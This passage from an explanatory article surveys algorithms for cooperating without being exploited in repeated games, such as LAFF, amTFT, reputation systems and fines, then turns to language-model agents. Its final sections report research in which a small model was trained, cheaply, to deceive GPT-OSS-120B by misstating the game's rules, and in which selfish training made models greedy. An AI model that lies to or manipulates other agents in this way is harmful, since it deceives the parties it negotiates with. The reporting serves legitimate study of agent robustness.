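The slack allows for bad luck and for payoff lost while learning, and it shrinks the longer the expert has been in use. LAFF therefore gives a promising expert time to work but eventually drops it if it keeps falling short. The table shows the order and the targets for Chicken, and how LAFF would play against an opponent that always dares.

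| Expert | Target | Against an opponent that always dares |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Follower | 1 | Learns to yield for 0.25, then switches to taking turns |
| Bully Leader | 1 | Dares every round and gets 0 |
| Conditional Follower | 0.625 | Takes turns and gets 0.125 |
| Egalitarian Leader | 0.625 | Takes turns and gets 0.125 |
| Conditional Follower | 0.25 | Takes turns and gets 0.125 |
| Conditional Maximin | None | Yields, then goes back to taking turns for good |

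Two more tests make LAFF hard to bully. The Conditional Follower checks whether its own payoff meets a chosen fairness threshold, here 0.625. If it doesn't, the opponent may be exploiting it, so it hands over to the Egalitarian Leader. The Conditional Maximin expert checks the opponent's payoff instead, and also hands over to the Egalitarian Leader if the opponent is getting more than its fair value. In the last row, LAFF yields at first, but the opponent then earns 1 instead of 0.625, so LAFF stops yielding and bullying no longer benefits the opponent.

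DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two guarantees that hold with high probability. The first is that LAFF does nearly as well as it could against each class of opponent. Against a bounded-memory opponent that allows LAFF a fair payoff, the benchmark is the best response. Against an adversary, it is LAFF's own security value. The benchmark is the selfish split with an unconditional follower and the fair value with a conditional one. LAFF's total shortfall from the benchmark grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so a game must be eight times as long to halve the average shortfall per round. The second guarantee is that a bounded-memory bully can't average more than its own fair value in the long run, provided that LAFF can enforce a fair solution.

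The first guarantee has the exception mentioned earlier for suspected exploiters. It also requires very long games, because LAFF learns separately for each situation it can remember. With two actions per player and a memory of only two rounds, there are 1,024 situations, counting the shared random signals that players use to take turns.

### LAFF against bullies and followers

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF and seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and 50 trials per pairing. The table shows average payoffs over all the games for three kinds of first player against three kinds of second player, with the first player's payoff listed first.

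| First player | Against Q-learning | Against LAFF | Against a bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.44 |
| LAFF | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.61 |
| Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.85 |

A player who expects to meet Q-learning does best by bullying it. Against LAFF, bullying was one of the worst of the eight algorithms tested, and LAFF itself was the best. Two players using LAFF therefore had no reason to switch to another of the eight. But a bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, and if both players try to bully, each gets less than half of the maximum.

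LAFF does worse than Q-learning when the bully doesn't react to this deterrence. As second player against the bully, LAFF got 0.49 and Q-learning got 0.63. Suppose a share p of first players bully regardless, and the others choose the algorithm that earns them most against the second player. LAFF then earns an average of 0.49p + 0.74(1 − p), compared with 0.63 for Q-learning, whose opponents all bully it. LAFF does better if p is below about 44 percent. This figure is rough because it assumes that opponents know which algorithm they will face.

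In a simulated population where successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over completely on average across 1,000 runs. However, DiGiovanni and Tewari scored each algorithm by the worse of its average payoffs as first and second player, which penalises algorithms that do well in only one role. In three of the individual games, LAFF also kept falling short of its benchmark against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, possibly because the switching tests were hard to tune or the games were too short.

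LAFF treats Q-learning almost exactly as the bully does, earning 0.90 while Q-learning earns 0.66. It is therefore hard to exploit but not prosocial. Removing the Bully Leader would help, though LAFF would lose the first guarantee for unconditional followers. It wouldn't be enough, because the Conditional Follower would still learn to defect against an unconditional cooperator, which is the best response. A prosocial version would need to stop maximising its payoff once it reaches its fair value.

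### Partners an agent can't safely test

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no algorithm can guarantee the best response to both grim trigger and always cooperate. The two behave identically until the agent defects. Defecting every round earns 5 points a round against always cooperate, but grim trigger never cooperates again after a single defection. An agent that never defects earns 3 points a round against either strategy, which is 2 fewer than it could earn against always cooperate.

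An agent that doesn't want to exploit unconditional cooperators doesn't need to run this test, because it can cooperate with both kinds of opponent and get everything it wants. But a similar problem arises even when both players want the same thing. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which Alice chooses between two actions and gets 2 points if Bob chooses the matching one. Bob starts with one of the two and sticks to it as long as Alice matches it. If she ever doesn't, he switches permanently to a safe third action, which gives her 1 point. Alice doesn't know which action Bob will start with, so the most she can guarantee on average is 1.5 points.

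Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action with every partner, even if every partner is forgiving. A partner is forgiving if, once Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average score doesn't depend on what she did before. The proof uses a game with N actions in which both players get 1 point if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't.

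If Alice explores for a while and then settles on one action, Bob can choose at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. She could have averaged 1, but she gets at most about 2/N. If she never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current action and starts matching it only after that. She keeps leaving too soon and averages about 1/N. Alice could also randomise between settling and exploring forever, but she would still lose at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round against some partner. With ten actions, that is 0.32 out of a possible 1.

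Earlier algorithms avoided this result by assuming that Alice can judge any action within a fixed number of rounds, regardless of how she played before. That assumption can fail against ordinary learners. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has spent a thousand rounds on one action, she has to play the other for more than a thousand rounds before he responds to the change.

Despite this result, an agent can still guarantee its security value against any partner. The partner in the proof is also very strange. Bob knows Alice's algorithm in full and uses it to avoid cooperating with her, although he loses as much as she does. When Alice randomises between settling and exploring, a computer may not even be able to carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given its beliefs about the agent. They leave open which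 algorithms would succeed under that assumption.

### Partners with another idea of fairness

LAFF punishes an opponent when LAFF earns less than its own fairness threshold, but the opponent may be following a different standard in good faith. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls this normative disagreement, which is disagreement about how to choose among outcomes that benefit both players. It describes each player's standard with a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are overall. Such disagreement is a serious obstacle in bargaining problems that treat the two sides differently, but it isn't a problem in simple social dilemmas or when the players have identical goals.

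The prisoner's dilemma becomes such a problem if the partner's payoffs are doubled, as in the earlier comparison of bargaining solutions. Under the egalitarian standard, the agent sometimes defects as planned and averages 3.5 points in the original units, while the partner averages 2.25. Under the Nash standard, each gets 3. If the agent enforces the egalitarian standard and the partner enforces the Nash standard, the partner treats the planned defections as betrayals and punishes them, and the agent treats the punishment as a betrayal in turn. They can end up defecting permanently and getting 1 point each. Accepting the Nash standard would have lowered the agent's average by only half a point.

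*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* proposes policies that can follow different norms depending on the circumstances, and builds examples from Lerer and Peysakhovich's learned version of tit-for-tat. A bully could exploit this flexibility by presenting whatever split it wants as its idea of fairness. An agent that accepts any standard is a follower again. If the agent accepts only a short list of standards chosen in advance, the worst a dishonest partner can do is pick the one that suits the agent least. With the two standards above, the agent would then lose half a point a round.

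Another approach is to settle the standard before the game. Clifton and Riché consider several parties who each send a learning agent to act for them. In their method, learning tit-for-tat, as Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, describe it, each agent does the following:

1. It starts with a welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's payoffs.
2. It learns the combination of policies that maximises that function, and plays its own part.
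3. It punishes the other agent if it detects that the other isn't learning in the same way.

Ordinary tit-for-tat responds to the other player's last move, whereas this method responds to how the other player learns. It aims for a learning equilibrium, in which nobody gains by using a different learning algorithm. Exploiting the agent's learning process should then be unprofitable, because the agent punishes the attempt itself. This requires the agent to detect such attempts reliably, but an honest learner also tries bad moves while it explores, and those moves may look like cheating.

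The parties also have to choose compatible welfare functions. Clifton and Riché point out that there are usually many learning equilibria and that parties who choose independently may do badly. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Perolat, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) avoids this difficulty by studying symmetric games, where the fair split is usually obvious. Its algorithm settles into behaviour like tit-for-tat. The paper proves that the algorithm is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games, so a selfish player can't raise its long-run score by using a different one.

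### Regret when the opponent responds

Ordinary regret ignores the retaliation that a defection would have provoked, so it makes tit-for-tat look like a bad strategy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated policy regret, which compares the agent's result with what another strategy would have earned, including the opponent's responses to that strategy. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate with each other have almost no regret. Either could have gained at most 2 points in the entire game, by defecting in the last round.

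This kind of regret is much harder to keep low. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so in general unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the opponent's have imperfect memory. Without limits on memory, the measure is essentially the one Loftin and Oliehoek used for their impossibility result.

Liu and colleagues give algorithms for cases with stronger conditions. One uses a simplified measure that considers changing the agent's strategy in only one round at a time. For two players, its guarantee requires that no history change the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7, so it covers only players who hardly reciprocate. Such a player can, at most, cooperate 53 percent of the time after one history and 47 percent after another, a difference of less than 7 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent that reacts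 only to the other side's last move needs a difference of at least 50 points to deter a patient opponent from defecting, or 67 if it always returns cooperation.

A second algorithm keeps the full measure low even when the opponent reacts much more strongly, for example by playing tit-for-tat with some random moves. It assumes that the opponent remembers a fixed number of rounds and doesn't change its strategy much over the game. Halving the average regret can take 16 times as many rounds.

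The experiment used a stag hunt in which both players ran the first algorithm, with memories of one to three rounds. The paper reports that, across 10,000 runs from random starting points, the algorithm can lead players to the better of the two equilibria. Neither player was trying to exploit the other, so the experiment didn't test security.

Even a perfect version of this guarantee wouldn't protect an agent from a bully. An agent has low repeated policy regret if it responds nearly optimally to how its opponent reacts, which is what a follower tries to do. Against a player who always dares in Chicken, an agent that yields every time gets 0.25 and has no regret. An agent that insists on taking turns, as LAFF does, gets 0.125, so its regret is 0.125 per round. This counts as poor play because regret is calculated with the opponent's strategy held fixed. LAFF accepts the loss to give opponents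 less reason to choose that strategy.

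## Does the defence work in complex environments and among many players?

Tit-for-tat can copy a defection because the prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and one of them is labelled uncooperative. Few real situations have moves labelled this way. When a player in a video game moves left instead of right, or a supplier ships an order next week instead of this week, whether that is a betrayal depends on how it affects everyone's later payoffs. Groups add another problem, because an agent that stops cooperating to punish one member also hurts the members who did nothing wrong.

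### Putting a price on a betrayal

In 2017, two researchers at Facebook proposed two ways to make tit-for-tat work without labelled moves. In one of them, Lerer and Peysakhovich had the agent estimate how much its partner gained from each suspicious move. They called the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. (In a Markov game, play passes through a series of states, such as positions on a board, and each state depends on the one before it and on both players' moves.)

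The agent first prepares two policies by playing against a copy of itself. If training rewards each copy with the sum of both players' points, the copies learn a cooperative policy. If it rewards each copy with its own points only, they learn a selfish one. In the real game the agent starts with the cooperative policy and does the following after each of its partner's moves:

1. It compares the move with the one the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If they match, it carries on.
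2. If they differ, it simulates many continuations from the actual move and many from the recommended one, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the estimated gain from the deviation.
3. It adds this gain to a running total, the partner's debit.
4. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

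The agent compares payoffs rather than moves, so a partner that is equally cooperative but has a different style accumulates no debit. The earlier grim trigger agent did not tolerate such differences.

In the prisoner's dilemma, as calculated earlier, the agent has to punish a defection for two rounds to make it unprofitable. Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT then cooperates again whatever the partner did during the punishment. A permanent defector therefore gets 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33 per round, while the agent averages 0.67. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 gives the same averages, and here too the agent's total loss grows without limit. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making the punishment harsher each time. If each punishment lasted twice as long as the one before, the agent would lose 9 points to a permanent defector in a thousand rounds instead of 334.

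Under ideal conditions, amTFT also provably deters exploitation. Suppose that, in every state, the most the partner could gain from a single deviation, divided by δ, is less than it would lose by moving from permanent cooperation to permanent selfishness. Then even a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma this requires δ above 1/2, essentially the same condition as for grim trigger. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the exact values and that all ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the proceeds in the same way. If some ways of cooperating are incompatible or divide the proceeds differently, the players must also choose among several fair outcomes.

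In Coins, the grid game described earlier, amTFT came close to this ideal. It earned 63 points with a copy of itself, compared with 68 for unconditional cooperators. Against selfish agents, its Safety score was −16, while the unconditional cooperator's was −58. A partner earned 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by playing selfishly, whereas selfish play against the unconditional cooperator earned 109. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish learner against amTFT, and it learned to cooperate, which left both players better off. A different learner might still have found a way to cheat.

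The other test was a version of the video game Pong in which a player gets 1 point for scoring and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together by never scoring. Agents trained selfishly averaged −7 against each other, while two amTFT agents averaged −2. It is less clear how safe amTFT was in this game. The main results give a Safety score of −1, the full table of match results implies −4, and the same researchers' next paper gives −5.2. By any of these figures, amTFT was much safer than the unconditional cooperator, which scored about −18.

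The method's biggest weakness is that the agent has to see every move and needs a simulator of the game that includes the partner's rewards. Replacing the simulations with a learned estimate reduces the computation needed, but any bias in the estimate adds up over the game. If the agent overestimated the partner's gain by 0.01 points per move, an innocent partner would have a debit of 5 points by the end of a 500-move game.

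### Judging a partner by results

An agent may be unable to see its partner's moves at all. For this case, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed an agent that watches only its own payoff. It prepares the same two policies as before, then cooperates while its average payoff is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below. The threshold is

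(1 − α) × (average when both cooperate) + α × (average when only the agent cooperates),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma the two averages are 3 and 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem describes the players' average payoffs in the long run. If the partner always cooperates, both players' averages approach those of full cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's average below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. This is because once the agent's average stays below the threshold, the agent plays selfishly for good, and since the two selfish policies form an equilibrium, the partner can't do better than play selfishly too. A partner who wants to restore cooperation can do so faster by giving the agent extra points, which they call "giving flowers to apologize."

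Under the theorem, a partner can still profit by keeping the agent's average just above the threshold. With α = 0.1, an exploiter can defect in one round out of ten. The agent then averages 2.7 and keeps cooperating, while the exploiter averages 3.2, more than the 3 it would get from cooperating every round. In general, the exploiter can average 3 + 2α. It can also save its defections for later. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, it can defect about 110 times in a row before the agent's average falls to 2.7.

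Lowering α reduces what an exploiter can take, but makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for defection. Suppose a partner's cooperation gives the agent 30 points with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, which still averages 3. After 20 rounds with a partner who always cooperates, the agent has a 12 percent chance of having received nothing, the same result as if the partner had always defected. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the same point with an experiment in which one person chooses which of two dice to roll to divide some money. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually doesn't. An agent that judges by results punishes whoever rolled an unfair split, even if that person chose the fairer die. The human participants also responded more to the roll than to the choice of die.

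Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in Fishery, where two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, swim across, and are mature when they arrive. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so each player should leave the young fish for the other. In 22 pairings with fixed partners, the agent kept cooperating with cooperators, and selfish players soon could no longer fully exploit it.

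They then compared it with amTFT in Pong and in a riskier version. In ordinary Pong, a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent scores. In the risky version, the player loses 20 points with probability 1/10 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same. The table gives each agent's score with a copy of itself, its Safety, and how much more a partner earned by cooperating than by playing selfishly.

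| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0, −18.4, −12.3 | −0.7, −23.6, −12.8 |
| Judges its own payoff | 0, −4.6, 3.3 | −0.2, −12.2, −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6, −5.2, 2.6 | −3.6, −3.1, 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and needed far less computation. In risky Pong, the simpler agent was too slow to detect exploitation in a game of 1,000 steps, and its partner earned 5.7 points more by playing selfishly. amTFT still deterred selfish play because it estimates a move's likely effects before the damage occurs, but it cooperated less well with a copy of itself.

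The simpler agent has one advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. A permanent defector takes 1 point from it in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the agent's average never recovers enough for it to cooperate again. This advantage doesn't carry over to every game, and Peysakhovich and Lerer say their method gives no general guarantee against adversaries.

### Controlling payoffs when the game changes

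An agent could avoid judging individual moves by tying its partner's long-run payoff to its own. Zero-determinant strategies do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and McAvoy and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to games whose payoffs change from state to state.

Tit-for-tat shows how the control works. Let the agent's lead be its own payoff in a round minus its opponent's. Ignoring discounting, the agent can force equal averages if it can find a number ψ (psi) for each of its own moves such that, whatever the opponent does,

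lead in this round = ψ(agent's move now) − ψ(agent's next move).

For tit-for-tat, ψ is 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the opponent defects while the agent cooperates, the lead is −5, and the right-hand side is 0 − 5 because the agent defects next. If the agent defects while the opponent cooperates, the lead is 5, and the right-hand side is 5 − 0. When the rounds are added up, every ψ cancels except the first and last. The total lead therefore can't keep growing, so the two players' average payoffs become equal.

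In a changing environment, ψ also depends on the state, and the condition must hold for every state and every move the opponent could make. With discounting, it also needs a correction for the first round. Solving the condition by hand is rarely practical, so McAvoy and colleagues had the agent learn a solution. One neural network represents the strategy and another represents ψ, and training adjusts both to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, the agent trained against 100 random opponents, one after another, and learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat. The two players' payoffs were then nearly equal whatever the opponent did. The method also worked in a two-state version of Coins.

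In another test, each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by rounds with no payoffs. The agent remembered only the previous round, but the moves made in these empty rounds let it carry a punishment over to the next round that counted. Against selfish learners, both players' payoffs rose on average over 100 runs. Some learners found cooperation quickly and others got stuck, even though the agent had made cooperation the most profitable choice for all of them.

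This kind of control requires the agent to know both players' rewards, and in these tests it also saw the state and both players' last moves. Equal payoffs count as fair only if the game treats the players alike overall. The agent must also keep to its strategy even while its own payoff is falling. In some games, no suitable strategy exists. McAvoy and colleagues give an example with three levels of cooperation, in which the agent tried to enforce a generous split that was mathematically impossible. The strategy it learned still led selfish opponents to the best joint outcome, so an approximate solution may be good enough.

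Equal payoffs don't protect the agent from an adversary, who can lower both players' payoffs. In Chicken, an adversary can hold the agent below its security value this way, as happens to a player using tit-for-tat.

### When agents can pay each other

Some researchers let agents send each other part of their rewards, so that one can pay another to do something useful. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, shows how this opens a new route to exploitation. The measure of exploitation is

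max(0, what the agent earns learning alone − what it earns with payments),

where the second amount includes payments received and subtracts payments made.

In a small game called Escape Room, one player has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door. Chelărescu set the reward for leaving at 1.1 points. Agents that learned independently stayed where they were and earned 0. When agents could pay each other, they learned to cooperate, with one paying the other to pull the lever. But the payer then learned that it could stop paying. The other agent kept pulling the lever out of habit, at a loss, while its partner kept the whole reward.

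The proposed remedy was an extra action that let an agent refuse a payment. The sender still lost what it had offered, which was meant to teach it to make fair offers. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents went back to staying put. This may be partly because the game leaves almost nothing to bargain over. Pulling the lever loses 1 point and the door gives 1.1, so a fair payment has to fall between those two numbers. The remedy also seems to come too late, because the loss begins when payments stop, and then there is nothing to refuse. An agent that stopped pulling the lever whenever it wasn't paid for its last turn would lose at most one point, like tit-for-tat. Chelărescu makes a similar comparison with workers who strike when their wages stop.

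In a larger game, Cleanup, the agent that paid lost. One agent cleaned a river so that apples could grow, and the other picked the apples and paid for the cleaning. The cleaner ended up with about 100 points and the picker with about −60, although each would have earned about 5 by learning alone. The payments raised the total from about 10 to 40 but left the picker about 65 points worse off. Refusing rewards wouldn't have helped the picker, because it lost points by paying too much.

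The exploitation measure can miss some exploitation. In the original Escape Room, the door gives 10 points, but independent learners both go to it, find it closed and lose 1 point each. An agent that pulls the lever without compensation also loses 1 point, the same as an independent learner, so the measure counts no exploitation even though the agent's partner gets 10 points.

### Punishing a group for one member's defection

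So far the agent has had only one partner to punish. Now suppose that Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan each receive 1 point per round and can keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool triples, and the four share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.75 of it, so keeping it leaves that player 0.25 better off and each of the other three 0.75 worse off.

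| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan are playing a game in which each player gets 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Dan stops contributing. If Ann stops too, in the spirit of tit-for-tat, Dan's payoff falls from 3.25 to 2.5. But Ben and Cara also lose 0.75 each, so two thirds of the damage falls on players who have done nothing wrong. They may well think Ann is free riding too.

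The group could agree that everyone will stop contributing permanently once anyone fails to contribute. This is a powerful deterrent, because Dan would gain 0.25 once and lose 2 in every later round. It is also very fragile, because a single accident ends cooperation. If each player has a 1 percent chance of accidentally failing to contribute in each round, four players have only a 67 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident, compared with 82 percent for two players.

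Under a milder rule, each player contributes the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. Against a permanent free rider, contributions shrink by a third each round, so Dan would soon earn less than if he had kept contributing. But the group never fully recovers from a single accident. If Dan misses one contribution and then follows the rule, each player's contribution settles at 0.75 points, and each earns 2.5 instead of 3. Two tit-for-tat players also average 2.5 after a slip, for much the same reason.

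The group could also ignore a single free rider. The contributors would still get 2.25 each, more than the 1 point they can guarantee themselves, but Dan would earn 3.25 indefinitely. Anyone who understood the rule would want to be the one free rider it allows. To avoid this choice, the agent needs a response that affects Dan but not Ben or Cara.

### Leaving for a new partner

When people interact in pairs, an agent can simply leave a partner who defects. Nobody else suffers, and the agent is free to cooperate with someone better. (In the pool, leaving works only if Ann can take Ben and Cara with her.)

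But the defector can leave too. Suppose everyone cooperates with new partners and knows nothing about their past. Dan can defect on each partner once, leave before anyone retaliates, and earn 5 points every round. Tit-for-tat guarantees that an agent loses at most one point per partner, so an agent that keeps meeting strangers can lose a point to each of them.

One defence is to make switching partners less rewarding by starting each new relationship with mutual defection, which researchers call a hazing period. If this period lasts one round, Dan can cheat each partner and move on, getting 1 and then 5, an average of 3. Staying with one partner and cooperating also averages 3 in the long run, so if he is at all impatient he still prefers to cheat. If the period lasts two rounds, he gets 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, and cheating leaves him worse off.

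Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, tested whether learning agents would discover such a system themselves. Twenty Q-learning agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, in episodes of 20 rounds. Either player could end the partnership after each round, and players without a partner were paired at random with no information about each other. The agents could behave differently in the first round of a partnership than in later ones.

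When the researchers instead paired everyone at random each round, the agents quickly learned to defect. With the option to leave, they learned to defect when they first met a partner, but usually to stay even if that partner defected, because a new one would too. In later rounds most cooperated, either always or by playing tit-for-tat, and many left partners who defected. Mutual cooperation stabilised at about 75 percent of outcomes after 5 million episodes. In the episodes examined closely, the cooperators had paired up with each other, and the remaining defectors mostly met other defectors.

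Cooperation fell to about 60 percent when the agents could also treat the second round differently. Most then learned to defect in the first two rounds, in line with the arithmetic above. Two rounds of hazing account for only 10 percent of an episode if nobody changes partners, so most of the shortfall must have come from agents switching partners, experimenting or continuing to defect. Russell and colleagues suggest that the extra options made it harder for the agents to recognise which strategies worked well in the long run.

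A prosocial agent that cooperates on first meeting would lose a point to nearly every new partner in this population, and some agents had learned to collect 5 points when a partner cooperated and then leave immediately. It would do better to join in the hazing by defecting against new partners at first and cooperating afterwards. The study also did not test the system against an agent trained to exploit it, so it is better evidence that cooperation can arise this way than that the cooperation is secure.

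### Acting on a partner's record

Hazing is necessary only because strangers arrive without a known history. If Ann could find out how strangers like Dan had treated others, she could cooperate with the honest ones at once and refuse to cooperate with the rest. Refusing would also punish dishonest strangers at no immediate loss to her, because defecting always gives her a higher payoff in a single round.

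Whether the defence works depends on what the record contains. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which players meet at random and each sees a small sample of the partner's past behaviour. Earlier theories of how such communities sustain cooperation fail once a few players follow fixed habits regardless of their payoffs.

If the record shows only whether the partner cooperated or defected in the past, the only stable outcome at the payoffs used here is that everyone defects. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so players have the most to gain by defecting on partners with good records, which is the opposite of what the community needs. If defecting gained more against defectors than against cooperators, a simple rule could support cooperation. Players would cooperate if they saw no defections in the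 sample, sometimes defect if they saw one, and always defect if they saw two or more.

Suppose instead that the record shows only whether an encounter ended in conflict, not who was to blame. To deter a defection that gains 2 points, the community has to respond with at least two thirds of a defection on average, because the cheat loses 3 points from each one. But the victim's record shows the same conflict as the cheat's, so the victim gets punished too. Each defection then leads to at least four thirds of a new one on average, and defection spreads through the population. Heller and Mohlin prove that this kind of record supports cooperation only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is less than half the cooperator's loss. Here the gain is 2 and half the loss is 1.5, so the condition fails.

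Showing both players' moves doesn't solve the problem at these payoffs. Cooperation would require so much punishment that a player seen defecting on a cooperator would more likely be a punisher than a cheat. Records can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma if they show only how a player treated partners who cooperated. Defecting on a defector then isn't recorded, so Ann can refuse to cooperate with Dan without damaging her reputation. Contrite tit-for-tat makes a similar distinction between justified and unjustified defections, but here an outsider has to be able to tell them apart.

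The theory assumes that records are accurate and that nobody can tamper with them. It also assumes unlimited patience, so a player gains nothing by exploiting a good reputation, though a less patient player might. If a player has dealt honestly 100 times and betrayed a partner 10 times, a new partner who checks two of those deals at random has an 83 percent chance of seeing only honest ones. If Dan can return under a new name, his record disappears, and the community has to go back to treating strangers with suspicion.

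### Punishing only the offender

In the common pool, the players could agree that anyone may give up 0.1 points to take 0.3 from another player. Dan gains 0.25 by not contributing, so if Ann fines him once, he ends up with 2.95, slightly less than the 3 he would have got by contributing. The fine takes nothing from Ben and Cara. If it persuades Dan to contribute again, Ann gets back 0.75 in the next round for the 0.1 she gave up.

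But Ben and Cara get the same 0.75 without spending anything, so each of the three would like someone else to impose the fine. This is a second free-rider problem, and it gets worse if one fine isn't enough. If each fine takes only 0.2 points, a single fine leaves Dan with 3.05, and he carries on. Two would stop him, but nobody gains by being the only one to impose a fine, so all three may wait indefinitely. The group could also fine those who fail to punish, but someone would have to spend points on those fines too.

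Fines also make everyone less secure. Without them, Ann could guarantee herself 1 point per round by keeping her money. If each of the other three can take 0.3 from her, she can guarantee herself only 0.1. Exploiters can use fines too. Dan can answer every fine with one of his own, which takes three times as much from Ann as from him, or he can threaten to fine her unless she lets him free-ride.

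An outside authority could collect the fines and spare the players that burden. Researchers have tried contracts and mediators based on this idea with language models. The authority would need reliable information about who defected, and the players would have to trust it not to misuse its power to fine them.

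## How exploitable are today's language-model agents?

A language model plays a game according to habits formed by human writing and its developers' training, rather than a fixed rule like tit-for-tat. Early studies disagreed about those habits. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after one bad experience, much like grim trigger. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Fontana and colleagues, which found early models especially forgiving compared with people. Both findings concern models that are long out of date, and developers replace models quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all tested in 2026, had successors by October of that year.

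### How ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play ten-round games against copies of themselves. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each copy was rewarded only for its own points and treated the other as part of the environment. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about it. Every model initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to it during training.

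The same thing happened in a more complex game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values it at 1. Each sends the other a message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their demands. Both players see the hands and demands before the next round, so a player can punish a lie.

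Two honest players do best if the winner asks for all ten coins and the loser asks for none. The winner then gets 100 points, and each player averages 50 per round over a long game. If both always ask for ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. That average is also the security value, because a player who asks for all ten coins always gets at least five.

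The trained models ended up at 27.5. They reported their hands truthfully but then asked for all the coins. Training made them greedy unintentionally, because asking for more coins never lowers a player's score in the current round and nothing in training gave them reason to expect retaliation or reward later.

### A small model that exploits a larger one

Piche and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed and ran with low reasoning effort. The exploiter played badly at first. After about 50 training steps (about 3,200 games, at 64 games per batch), it began to win points at its opponent's expense, and the gap kept growing.

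One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, the exploiter would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. The larger model accepted. In a conversation reproduced in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and never with whether its opponent might be lying. A player with the winning hand who asks for no coins gives up at least 50 points, because asking for all ten guarantees at least five.

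An exploiter trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, showed the same pattern after about 150 steps. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a single training run. The run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in model access fees.

Both victim models date from 2025 and might have detected the false claims with more reasoning effort. But the low price matters for newer models too. A person can change strategy after being cheated, and a stranger gets few chances to practise against them. But a developer may sell access to the same model to thousands of customers, any of whom can practise against it in private before using what they learn on someone else's agent.

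### How Advantage Alignment works

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller neural networks. Reinforcement learning assigns credit to each move. Training makes moves with positive credit more likely and moves with negative credit less likely. Under Advantage Alignment, the credit for the agent's move in round t is

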